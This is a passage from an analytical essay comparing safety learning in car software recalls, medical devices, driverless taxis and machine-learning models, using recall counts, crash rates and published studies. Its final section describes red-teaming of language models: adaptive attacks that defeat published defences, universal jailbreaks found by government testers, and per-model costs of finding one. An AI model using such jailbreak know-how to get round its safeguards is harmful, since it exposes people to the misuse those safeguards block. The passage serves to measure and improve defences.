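The longest count comes from *Software-Related Recalls and the Auto Industry's Ongoing Evolution* by Todd Warren (2024), an adviser at the automotive consultancy Envorso. It includes any recall whose description or repair mentions software. The earliest was in 1994, when BMW had to correct a locking system that could trap people inside the car. The table compares Warren's figures, and 2025 figures from his website AutoSoftToday, with NHTSA's totals.

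| Recall year | Software recalls a year | All recalls a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | Under 30 | 570–780 |
| 2010–2015 | 45–80 | 656–970 |
| 2016–2020 | 70–80 | 883–1,033 |
| 2021–2023 | Over 100 | 1,000–1,093 |
| 2024 | 167 | 1,073 |
| 2025 | 232 | 997 |

On these figures, software's share of recalls rose from under 5% before 2010 to 16% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, while the total number of recalls has stayed near 1,000 a year since 2016. The last jump may partly reflect how the site counts. In November 2025, Tengler reported 166 software recalls for the year so far, using the same database. The site's full-year figure would require 66 more in the remaining weeks, which would be unusually fast.

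Other sources give different figures. Digital Dealer counts only 119 software recalls in 2025. In a smaller set of recalls analyzed by a law firm and reported by TechSpot, software's share rose from 12% in 2014 to 23% in 2023. The pace may have slowed since. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* lists 39 software recalls in the first three months of 2026, covering 7.05 million vehicles.

Some of these recalls used software to address faults in other parts. In 2009 Toyota updated software in cars that had accelerated unexpectedly, mainly because floor mats had trapped the pedal. In 2025 Tesla used a remote update to deal with voltage problems and stress on circuit boards that were weakening the power steering in 376,000 cars, according to Quartz (2026). Some of the growth in software recalls therefore comes only from carmakers using software as a cheaper way to make repairs.

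A cheap software repair can also fail to fix a defect or can create a new one. AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* reports that Ford first responded to cracked fuel injectors, which could leak and start a fire, with a software repair in October 2022. It added replacement parts only in its fifth recall, in June 2025, by which time nearly 700,000 vehicles were involved. Volvo set out to replace the camera software in 413,151 cars and had reached 93% of them when it had to start again with a different update. A remote update to the brakes of Ford's electric Mustang caused some cars to lose power assistance for braking.

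AutoSoftToday reports that 13% of software recalls in 2025 needed further work, although its separate count for Ford alone implies at least 19%. If one repair in seven fails or adds a new fault, the failure rate falls more slowly than the Jelinski–Moranda model predicts.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering all of its US models equipped with Autopilot. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. NHTSA had been investigating it since 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles.

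NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. Investigators excluded crashes that another vehicle caused, those with unclear evidence and several other groups, leaving 467 crashes of three types. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In another 145, the car lost traction. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently switched off automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

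Attentive drivers could have avoided many of the frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could measure this. Yet in 82% of the crashes where they could see how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere.

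Tesla sent out a remote fix with five parts:

- It made the attention warnings larger and moved them higher on the screen in two models.
- It checked drivers more strictly just after they turned Autopilot on.
- It did the same when they approached traffic lights or stop signs away from highways.
- It suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly failed the checks.
- It offered a new setting, under which a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also turn off the cruise control and feel the car slow down.

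The update reached cars faster than almost any conventional recall. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90% of the recalled cars had it by the end of March 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025.

It is unclear whether the update made drivers safer. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy works. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, including crashes of all three types from the original investigation. When testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Tesla had also left the new setting off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while moving. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled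 to believe" much analysis had gone into showing that the changes would improve safety.

The 20 crashes don't establish whether the fix worked. They occurred in under five months, a rate of about four a month, compared with about 18 a month in the year to August 2023, when investigators counted 216 crashes of the same three types. But the count of 20 was preliminary, and many cars had received the update only partway through the period.

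Measuring the recall's effect on crashes requires knowing miles driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, with and without the update. Crash data are harder to get because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that police record. Even good data might not isolate the effect of the recall, because Tesla also changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks and sent separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads. More than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion.

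NHTSA's other Tesla investigations have had mixed results. In April 2026 it closed one into a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The feature had been involved in about 100 crashes but no injuries, and Tesla had improved its detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. A more serious investigation concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. NHTSA upgraded that investigation in March 2026 to cover about 3.2 million vehicles, according to heise online's *Tesla's remote control function*. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency was still waiting for some of Tesla's answers in August. NHTSA has also had to check an update from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, opening a query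 into its school-bus safety fix in November 2026.

Recalls by remote update put much less pressure on a company than the grounding of the 737 MAX did. At the costs Tengler cites, updating Tesla's two million cars would cost about $135 million, compared with $1 billion for conventional repairs, and owners could keep using Autopilot throughout. Tesla responded faster to a threat to its sales. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department ruled that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and gave Tesla 60 days to act or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla had stopped using the name in its marketing there by February, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Courts can also make defects expensive, and Tengler mentions a recent $200 million judgment against the company.

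### The Therac-25 overdoses

Medical device makers learned from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, how dangerous a software fault could be. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

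The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment used a far stronger electron beam, which struck a metal target between the beam's source and the patient. In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets. The software did not register the correction, and the strong beam reached the patient with no target in the way. In a later accident in Yakima, Washington, the software skipped a position check because a counter that could only hold numbers up to 255 had just returned to zero.

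AECL had reused code from an older model, the Therac-20, which had the same editing fault. That model had separate hardware locks that stopped the beam when its settings were unsafe, so the fault had only blown fuses. AECL left these locks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The old code's good record was not evidence that it would be safe in the new machine, because the locks had hidden its faults.

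The company was also slow to learn from the first accidents. Its safety analysis had left out software errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, engineers suspected a faulty switch, redesigned it and announced that the machine was vastly safer, but overdoses continued. Operators saw so many unexplained error messages that they had grown used to pressing a key to carry on. The hospital physicist and the operator in Tyler eventually worked out how to reproduce the fault themselves.

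The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in 1986 and required a plan to correct it. The final version of the plan included independent hardware locks. These locks keep working when someone rewrites the software, so they are a more durable fix than repairing either fault.

But it protected only patients treated with this machine. In Panama in 2000–2001, hospital staff entered data about protective shields in a way that another company's treatment-planning software accepted but handled wrongly, and 28 patients received overdoses. Locks on the radiation machine could not have helped, because the machine delivered the dose the staff had asked for.

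### How many device recalls come from software

The best evidence that updates cause device failures comes from the FDA's analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998, published in its guidance on testing software. The agency attributed 242 of the recalls (7.7%) to software. In 192 of those (79%), the company had introduced the fault while changing the software after the product first went on sale. Stable designs avoid this problem in aircraft.

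In *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (2013), Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues classed 1,210 of 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 as computer-related and traced about 64% of those to software. Software was therefore responsible for around 15% of all device recalls, twice the share in the earlier study. The two studies used different methods, and devices contained much more software by the later period, so the figures do not show that the typical program got worse.

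### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States read scans or other measurements. In a 2025 JAMA Health Forum paper, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Branden Lee and colleagues studied all 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, in 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason, followed by delays or loss of function.

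About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Lee and colleagues say this is roughly twice the share for all devices the FDA cleared through the same route, 510(k), and they suggest the agency's review misses early failures. To get 510(k) clearance, a company shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The route resembles the amended certificate that Boeing used for the 737 MAX.

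The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because many AI devices were only a year or two old when the study ended, so any recalls they had must have come early. Older kinds of device have had decades to accumulate late recalls.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices without clinical validation, meaning tests of performance on data from real patients, had more recalls. Such tests may catch faults before release. But publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for over 90% of the recalls. Large companies may sell more copies of each product and have better systems for collecting complaints, which would both reveal more faults. The study can't separate these explanations without the number of patients examined with each device.

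In 2026 Reuters reported on a navigation system for sinus surgery whose manufacturer had added AI to it in 2021. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events afterwards. These reports are unconfirmed, and the company that now owns the product says there is no credible evidence that AI caused any injury. Surgeons may also have used the system much more after 2021, which could explain some of the increase.

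### Approving changes in advance

A device maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that wants to retrain its AI every few months would therefore have to either apply constantly or let its product become outdated. To address this, Congress confirmed the FDA's power to approve planned changes in advance in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

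The company submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes each intended change, sets out how the company will develop, test and release it, and assesses its risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but it needs one for anything outside the plan.

Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. The company could plan to retrain the model on images from more types of scanner, and commit in advance to a set of test images and a minimum detection rate. If a new version falls below that rate, the company must not release it. The plan would not cover using the software to detect tumours, because that would be a new purpose.

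This gives regulated AI a substitute for a stable design. The FDA approves a method for testing each new version, and that method can stay the same while the model changes. The approach is sensible if the tests measure what matters to patients, since the FDA found that most software recalls came from later changes. The FDA still relies on the company to run the tests honestly, as the FAA relied on Boeing. An old set of test images also may not reveal a problem that arises with a new scanner.

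Advance approval suits a product with a narrow purpose much better than a general chatbot. A developer can specify what a stroke detector should find, but could hardly list everything people will ask a chatbot or set a pass mark for each use. Advance approval is also too recent for recall data to show whether it reduces failures.

### What would show whether these products are getting safer

Recall counts are a poor measure of harm. In early 2024 Tesla recalled 2.19 million cars because the typeface on some on-screen warning lights was too small. That recall covered more vehicles than the Autopilot recall, which followed an investigation of crashes that had killed 14 people. Recall counts, like counts of published software flaws, also rise when people look harder for defects, and a company that can fix defects cheaply has less reason to resist a recall. Recalls could therefore rise even as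 injuries fall.

For medical devices, nobody has the figures to check. Hospitals and manufacturers report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but the agency warns that these reports can't be used to calculate rates, because many events go unreported and it doesn't know how often doctors use each device.

Cars have much better outcome data. US road deaths fell from 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966, when Congress began federal regulation of car safety, to 1.08 in 2014, a decline of about 3.3% a year. Total deaths fell from about 51,000 a year to 33,000, even though miles driven roughly tripled. The death rate per mile then rose to 1.38 in 2021 and was about 1.2 in 2024. Software recalls more than doubled over the same decade.

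Software probably didn't cause that reversal. In a NHTSA survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, vehicle failure was the critical reason for only about 2%, and the driver's behaviour for 94%. Even if software faults had doubled the number of crashes from vehicle failures, total crashes would have risen by only about 2%. For the same reason, the long decline before 2014 is weak evidence about software. Much of it came from seat belts, better roads and less drunk driving.

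Driver-assistance systems make the distinction between vehicle and driver less clear, because a driver may stop paying attention when the car seems to drive itself. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations over the past decade into crashes of Teslas using such technology, and that people died in more than a dozen of those crashes. To calculate a harm rate from these cases, the agency would need complete crash reports and the miles driven with each version of the software, both of which it requested from Tesla in 2024.

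### A rate for regulated AI

For AI products under a safety regulator, a forecaster could start from the long-run trend for cars and expect accidental harm per use to fall by about 3% a year, less than half of aviation's 7%. Cars are probably a better match than aviation because most drivers, like most users of AI, have far less training and supervision than airline pilots. The estimate is rough, and the decade after 2014 shows that no improvement is also plausible. While use of AI is growing quickly, total harm would grow almost as fast as use even with a 3% yearly improvement.

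The device data give a rough estimate of how often faults occur, but not of how often they cause harm. If the 950 AI devices had been on the market for an average of four years, which is plausible because most are recent, the 182 recalls amount to about 5 per 100 devices each year. A forecaster should expect a roughly similar rate even from AI that a regulator has reviewed, and a higher one if the regulator or users look harder for faults.

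Remote updates could let AI developers improve on the 3%, because a good correction can reach nearly every user within months. But that improvement isn't certain. In the Autopilot recall, Tesla delivered its fix to almost all of the affected cars, and NHTSA still couldn't tell whether it worked.

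## Driverless taxis: AI under a transport regulator

NHTSA had to ask Tesla for the mileage it needed to judge the Autopilot recall. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes how far its cars travel with nobody at the wheel, and it must report their crashes. The cars use machine-learning models to interpret sensor data and help plan how to drive. Waymo's record is therefore probably the best available measurement of an AI system's harm rate.

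### Waymo's crash rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In its published safety data, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below a human benchmark of 3.77. That rate implies about 183 crashes, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent than the human benchmark. That estimate rests on about three Waymo crashes, but the upper end of its confidence interval is still only about 15% of the human rate. The crash figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

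Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates, leaving out freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe. They raise the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense city streets have more crashes per mile. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

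The latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction it found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo employees worked on both the study and the benchmark, so independent checks are valuable. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies road safety, told Understanding AI that Waymo has "been the best of the companies doing this" (*Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*).

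*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, is the most useful independent check. It uses crash reports that companies must file under a 2021 NHTSA order on automated driving. At first the order covered almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers don't call the police about such minor contact, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of them to the police.

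On this basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in 2021–2024, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. They had 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, where the choice of benchmark matters most, they had only 35% fewer crashes overall. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS benchmark is 1.27, because it covers the whole urban area and doesn't correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is about half the IIHS figure.

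Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

Some of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer people to injure. In nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the car was empty. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

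### Has the rate fallen with experience?

Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do, but to show a learning curve, their own crash rate must fall as they accumulate miles. Waymo's running totals combine every software version since the service began, which hides any recent change. Subtracting the totals through December 2025 from those through June 2026 gives a separate rate for the first half of 2026.

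| Period | Driverless miles | Injury crashes (approximate) | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2025 | 170.7 million | 122 | 0.71 (0.59–0.85) | 3.90 |
| January–June 2026 | 100.6 million | 61 | 0.61 (0.46–0.78) | 3.56 |

The rate was about 15% lower in 2026, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. The benchmark for the new miles was lower too, which suggests Waymo had expanded into areas with safer streets. Waymo's rate was 82% lower than human drivers' before 2026 and 83% lower in 2026. The calculation assumes that Waymo did not revise its older crash counts.

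Earlier data are no clearer. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023, based on only about three crashes. In the IIHS data, which use a stricter definition, Waymo's injury rate fell from 0.66 in 2023 to 0.20 in 2024. Those rates are based on about six crashes in the first year and eight in the second, so the drop may not reflect rapid learning.

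Data from the whole industry show a steeper fall. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that reported incidents involving automated vehicles in the United States fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Total incidents still rose from 537 to 1,021 because mileage more than tripled. Using yearly mileage as a proxy for cumulative mileage gives a *b* of about 0.47, close to the estimates for AI incidents in general and well below the 1 needed to stop total harm from growing. But the team had to extrapolate the 2025 mileage, and in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, which would lower the reported rate even if driving became no safer. In California, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found a downward trend in incidents per mile from 2020 to 2024, but it was not statistically significant.

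Waymo's crash rate appears to have stayed far below the human rate and may be falling slowly. Waymo probably did much of its learning before the service opened, since the project began in 2009 and tested its cars with human supervisors for years. It also has limited control over the crashes that remain, since better software can't do much about an inattentive driver behind a stopped car. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and Teoh and colleagues found that its cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to hit the vehicle in front, but only about 40% less likely to be hit from behind.

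Total harm from Waymo's cars is therefore growing almost as fast as their mileage. But Waymo's cars had 61 injury crashes in early 2026, and human drivers would have had about 360 over the same miles. If Waymo's rides replace human driving, road injuries fall even as its own crash count rises. Most other uses of AI have no comparable measure of the harm humans would cause doing the same work.

### Why deaths need far more miles

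Fatal crashes are so rare that a company can drive a long way without one even if its cars are no safer than average. Suppose fatal crashes occur at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is:

*P*(0) = *e*^(−*rn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a fatal crash, a researcher can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

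In the IIHS study, Waymo had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 0.022 in the same areas. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below the human rate, and about 680 million to show that it was 80% below.

Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both, another road user ran into the Waymo. With no fatal crashes, today's 271.3 million miles would put the upper bound at 0.011, or half the human rate. With two, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3, and the bound rises to 0.023, roughly the human rate. Waymo's fatality rate is probably lower than that, but the company acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to show a statistically significant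 difference.

The rule also works only if the cars stay the same. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles every three months, so it takes about eight months to drive 136 million miles, and it may change its software many times in that period. This problem would be worse for extreme AI risks, for which there may be no comparable data.

### School buses and the limits of a software fix

In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because their software had let them run into gates, chains and similar barriers. It had already installed a corrected version, and NHTSA closed its investigation that July. A fault involving school buses has been harder to correct.

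US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. The filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

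On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars to determine whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the update. The agency has not yet established whether the original fault caused them.

The update may have had an effect despite these incidents. Waymo has probably driven more miles since November 2025 than in all the years before, and schools have been watching its cars more closely. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not published the number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Waymo says that police have not cited it for passing a school bus since March.

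Even so, the regulator acted on near misses, as aviation authorities try to do, and checked whether the correction had worked, although it took almost a year to begin that check. The National Transportation Safety Board opened a separate investigation in 2026 after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main US rival until a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

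Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Its staff played a video of the crash in meetings with regulators but did not point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days.

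Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million fine, and later admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. As with the 737 MAX, losing permission to operate cost the company much more than the legal penalties did. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

### Did the safer companies win?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that safer self-driving companies have done better in the market. Waymo leads the US market, while Cruise no longer operates. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's programme never recovered, and the company sold it two years later. Teoh and colleagues likewise say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and end both programmes.

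Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and safety was not the only difference between them. Waymo started early and had Alphabet's money. Argo AI had no comparable scandal but closed in 2022 because Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. General Motors said it was leaving the business because of the cost of expansion and growing competition. A regulator, rather than customers, took Cruise off California's roads.

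Tesla is a harder case for the claim. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car who could intervene. Tesla has to report crashes, but it withheld the descriptions of its early robotaxi crashes as confidential. Companies don't have to report mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore can't compare Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's, and customers can't reliably reward the safer company. Tesla can also fund its taxis from car sales, so a poor safety record might not force it out as quickly.

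The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a driverless-taxi company can lose its business after one serious crash if a regulator can stop its cars and the public can see what happened.

### Conditions that general-purpose AI lacks

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, so it can study one environment before entering another. It has added cities gradually, kept its early service off freeways and avoided places with a lot of snow. Almost half of its crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. A chatbot developer, by contrast, usually releases a model to millions of people at once, and they can ask it about anything.

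Crashes are also easy to detect and attribute. They happen at a known time and place, and the car's sensors record them. The company that wrote the software usually operates the car, so it can't easily blame a customer for misuse. Harm from a chatbot may develop over weeks of private conversation, and people may disagree about whether the chatbot caused it. Laws such as California's SB 53 require AI developers to report only the most serious incidents, whereas NHTSA's order covers crashes that hurt nobody.

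Finally, few people have much to gain from making a driverless taxi crash. Protesters have immobilized cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and vandals have burned several, but these attacks don't spread to the rest of the fleet. By contrast, a fraudster who gets around a chatbot's safeguards can profit and share the method online.

Developers could recreate some of these conditions for narrower products. A company selling an AI system that advises hospital patients could start with one hospital, count consultations, report every suspected injury to a regulator and expand only if the injury rate stayed low. A developer could not do this for a model whose weights anyone can download.

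## Attacks on machine-learning models since 2013

Few people gain anything by making a driverless taxi crash, but researchers have attacked other machine-learning models for more than a decade. If developers learn from attacks the way aircraft manufacturers learn from accidents, each generation of models should be harder to attack than the last.

### Image classifiers

In 2013 two groups of researchers reported that image classifiers, models that name what a picture shows, could give wrong answers when someone altered the picture slightly. The change can be too small for a person to see. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

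Many defences followed, and other researchers soon broke many of them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. The next year, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and broke six completely and one partly. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen in 2020. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeat defences published at top conferences. In that respect, the field looks more like software, where companies repeatedly suffer the same kind of breach, than like aviation.

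### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

The inventors of these defences had tested them, but often only against existing attacks. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 attacks, finds that 900 of them work, and trains the model until only 10 do, cutting the success rate from 90% to 1%. Suppose also that 9,000 of another 10,000 possible attacks used to work, and that the training stopped only half of those. An attacker needs only one working attack and still has 4,500 to choose from.

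The average success rate of attacks is a poor measure of security because an attacker can keep using whichever attack works best. Security researchers prefer adaptive evaluation, in which the attackers may study the defence, change their methods and use substantial resources. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published language-model defences adaptively, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

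### Thirteen years of progress on images

RobustBench, an academic leaderboard launched in 2020, made results easier to compare by running the same set of strong attacks on every defence. Its maintainers also invite outsiders to try attacks tailored to particular models. In its best-known test, the attacker may change each colour value in a small photograph by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists top scores for 2021 and 2023, and the table adds leading models from other years.

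| Year | Robust accuracy | Same model's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.1% | 88.7% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

The error rate under attack fell from 56% in 2018 to 26% in 2024. From 2019 on, it fell by an average of about 8% a year, close to the 7% yearly fall in the risk of dying on an airline flight.

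Robustness is still very poor. The 2024 model misclassifies 26% of images when attacked and 6% when not. Undefended models can classify more than 99% of ordinary images correctly, but the attacks always succeed against them, according to CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks*. A developer therefore has to give up some accuracy on ordinary images to get a model that resists attack most of the time.

Much of the improvement came from larger models and more training images rather than from investigating failures in service. Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the 2024 model, projected that further scaling would bring slow gains towards a ceiling of about 90%. They estimated that people would do no better, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object. The test also assumes that attackers stay within the 3% limit, which real attackers have no reason to do.

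### How long it takes to jailbreak a model

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so whoever finds one can reuse it.

The strongest evidence that jailbreaking has become harder comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had studied more than 30 advanced systems. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to get the first model to answer questions about biological misuse. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

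The institute doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made them, so the comparison may partly reflect a difference between developers. It also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

Progress has been slower outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute's testers needed about 5 hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes to break those against other harmful content. Models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Their developers can't repair them after release.

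More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). The UK AI Security Institute attributes a model's resistance mainly to the effort its developer puts into defences. Security will therefore probably not improve automatically as models get smarter, but developers can improve it by putting more effort into defences.

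Expert time may soon stop being a good measure. The Decoder reports that in 2026 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The earlier figure for biology was similar, but the two tests covered different kinds of misuse, so the similarity doesn't show that well-defended models had stopped improving. In February 2026 the institute also announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Once a program can do the searching, the number of hours an expert would need is a poor measure of an attacker's effort.

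### What an attack costs

Money is a more general measure, since it can include both labour and computing. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models in July 2026. The researchers, who work with the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, tested whether the models would help with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

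| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two costs, from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds that apply only to an attacker who uses the same toolkit. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, so their test, though large, is fixed. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which the government testers had broken in six hours. OpenAI's updates may have helped, but an adaptive attacker could also have found something that the toolkit would miss.

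FAR.AI says the weaknesses can be fixed, because other developers already use defences against every class of attack that worked. If so, the two weaker models fell behind for lack of investment. The MAX crashes also raised a question about incentives more than knowledge, since people at Boeing already knew enough to prevent them.

### Do defences carry over to the next model?

AI safety can improve as aviation safety did only if developers carry lessons from one model to the next. Two developers seem to have done this. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or in the later Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

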